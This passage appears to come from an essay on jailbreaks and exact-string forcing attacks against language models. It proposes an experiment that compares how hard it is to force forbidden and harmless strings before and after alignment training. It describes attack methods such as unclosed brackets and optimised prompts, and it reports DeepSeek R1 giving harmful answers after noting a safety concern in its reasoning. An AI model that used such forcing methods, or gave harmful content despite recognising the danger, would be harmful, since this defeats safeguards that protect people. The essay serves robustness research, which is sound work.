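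Role confusion may also explain some forced strings, such as those Geiping and colleagues obtained with unclosed brackets. If it does, these attacks work because the model loses track of who is speaking, which could happen whether or not it is aligned. Even so, the researchers Willison quotes expect an endless series of new attacks unless models learn to identify roles reliably.

A different objection is that a language model has no single set of aims. It can play many characters, and some attacks work by replacing the helpful assistant with another one. One commenter compares asking whether the model is aligned to asking whether the human race is left-handed. The post's author replies that the safety of the whole system is what matters, so training would have to produce a well-behaved character and also keep it in charge when someone attacks the model. The author considers jailbreaks strong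 evidence that training has not kept the character in charge, but only weak evidence that it has not produced a well-behaved one.

This distinction also applies to forced strings, which show that an attacker can interrupt the usual assistant, at least for the length of the target. This isn't evidence that another character with worse aims has taken over, because a string of random digits, for example, expresses no aims.

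Models that reason before they answer provide evidence about whether alignment is shallow that forced strings can't. In Millière's tests of DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model released in early 2025, the model sometimes noted a safety concern in its reasoning but still gave the harmful answer. In another case, it wrote out the dangerous information while reasoning, then refused in its final answer. Failure to recognise the danger can't explain these results, although the model may have believed the user's excuse. Millière sees promise in training models to reason about safety rules, but notes that OpenAI's o1, trained this way, still failed against 28% of attacks in one test. Developers have since replaced both models.

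### A test with matched strings

Researchers could measure how much harder alignment makes it to force a string by comparing forbidden strings with harmless ones that would otherwise be equally hard to force. Refusal-breaking attacks have no equally simple comparison, because a model normally answers harmless requests without any attack. Exact-string forcing is therefore better suited to this measurement, and it doesn't require a judge model.

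The two strings in each pair should have the same number of tokens and the same log-probability after an ordinary prompt. They should also be similar in form, because the same low log-probability can come from one very unlikely token or from many moderately unlikely ones. One pair might be "Your cooking is a disgrace to this town" and "Your cooking is a credit to this town", if their probabilities turned out to be close. For each string, the researchers would look for the shortest prompt that forces it and count how many prompts the search tested. They would also ban prompts that share tokens with the target, as Jones and colleagues did, because copying from the prompt could make both strings easy to force.

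Researchers should match forbidden and harmless strings by their log-probability before alignment training, and then attack the model both as it was before training and as it is after. Suppose that a forbidden string and a harmless one both have a log-probability of −40 before training, and that afterwards they have −70 and −45. Matching on the aligned model would pair the forbidden string with some other harmless string at −70, so the comparison would leave out the forbidden string's drop in probability, which may be most of what training did.

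The results might look like this, with invented numbers:

| Median cost of forcing a string | Before alignment training | After alignment training |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless strings, shortest prompt | 9 tokens | 14 tokens |
| Forbidden strings, shortest prompt | 10 tokens | 20 tokens |
| Harmless strings, prompts tested | 40,000 | 80,000 |
| Forbidden strings, prompts tested | 45,000 | 360,000 |

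The extra prompt length due to alignment is

(20 − 10) − (14 − 9) = 5 tokens

and the extra computation is a factor of

(360,000 / 45,000) / (80,000 / 40,000) = 8 / 2 = 4

In this example, the harmless strings also become harder to force, because chat training makes any reply that ignores the user less likely. Subtracting that general effect leaves the added difficulty specific to forbidden strings. Comparing the two kinds of string only in the aligned model would give six tokens and a factor of 4.5, which overstates the effect of training because the forbidden strings were already slightly harder to force beforehand.

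A difference near zero would mean that attackers need no extra effort to force the strings the developer most wanted to prevent. That would be good evidence that alignment is easy to override, while a large difference would show that it resists optimised prompts. Neither result would establish what goals the model has.

Whether a difference is large enough depends on the attacker's budget. A commenter on the forum post points out that cryptography also has inputs that defeat the protection, such as the correct password, and that the defender's task is to make them too expensive to find. If forcing a harmless string costs 40 cents, a factor of four would raise the price to $1.60, which would deter almost nobody, while a factor of a million would raise it to $400,000.

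None of the forcing experiments described above made this comparison, and their published figures are a poor substitute for it. Geiping and colleagues used 8 or 16 tokens to force a two-word insult and 256 to force a long number, but this doesn't show that the forbidden string was easier to force, because they chose those prompt lengths in advance. The insult is also much shorter than the number and far more common in ordinary text. They separately measured the shortest prompts that worked for numbers of various lengths, but not for insults.

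The closest evidence is an experiment in which Schwarzschild and colleagues forced Llama-2-7B-Chat to output a famous quote, with and without a system prompt that banned such quotes. The ban barely increased the length of the prompt needed to force the quote. However, the ban was an instruction rather than a result of training, and the model had already memorised the quote.
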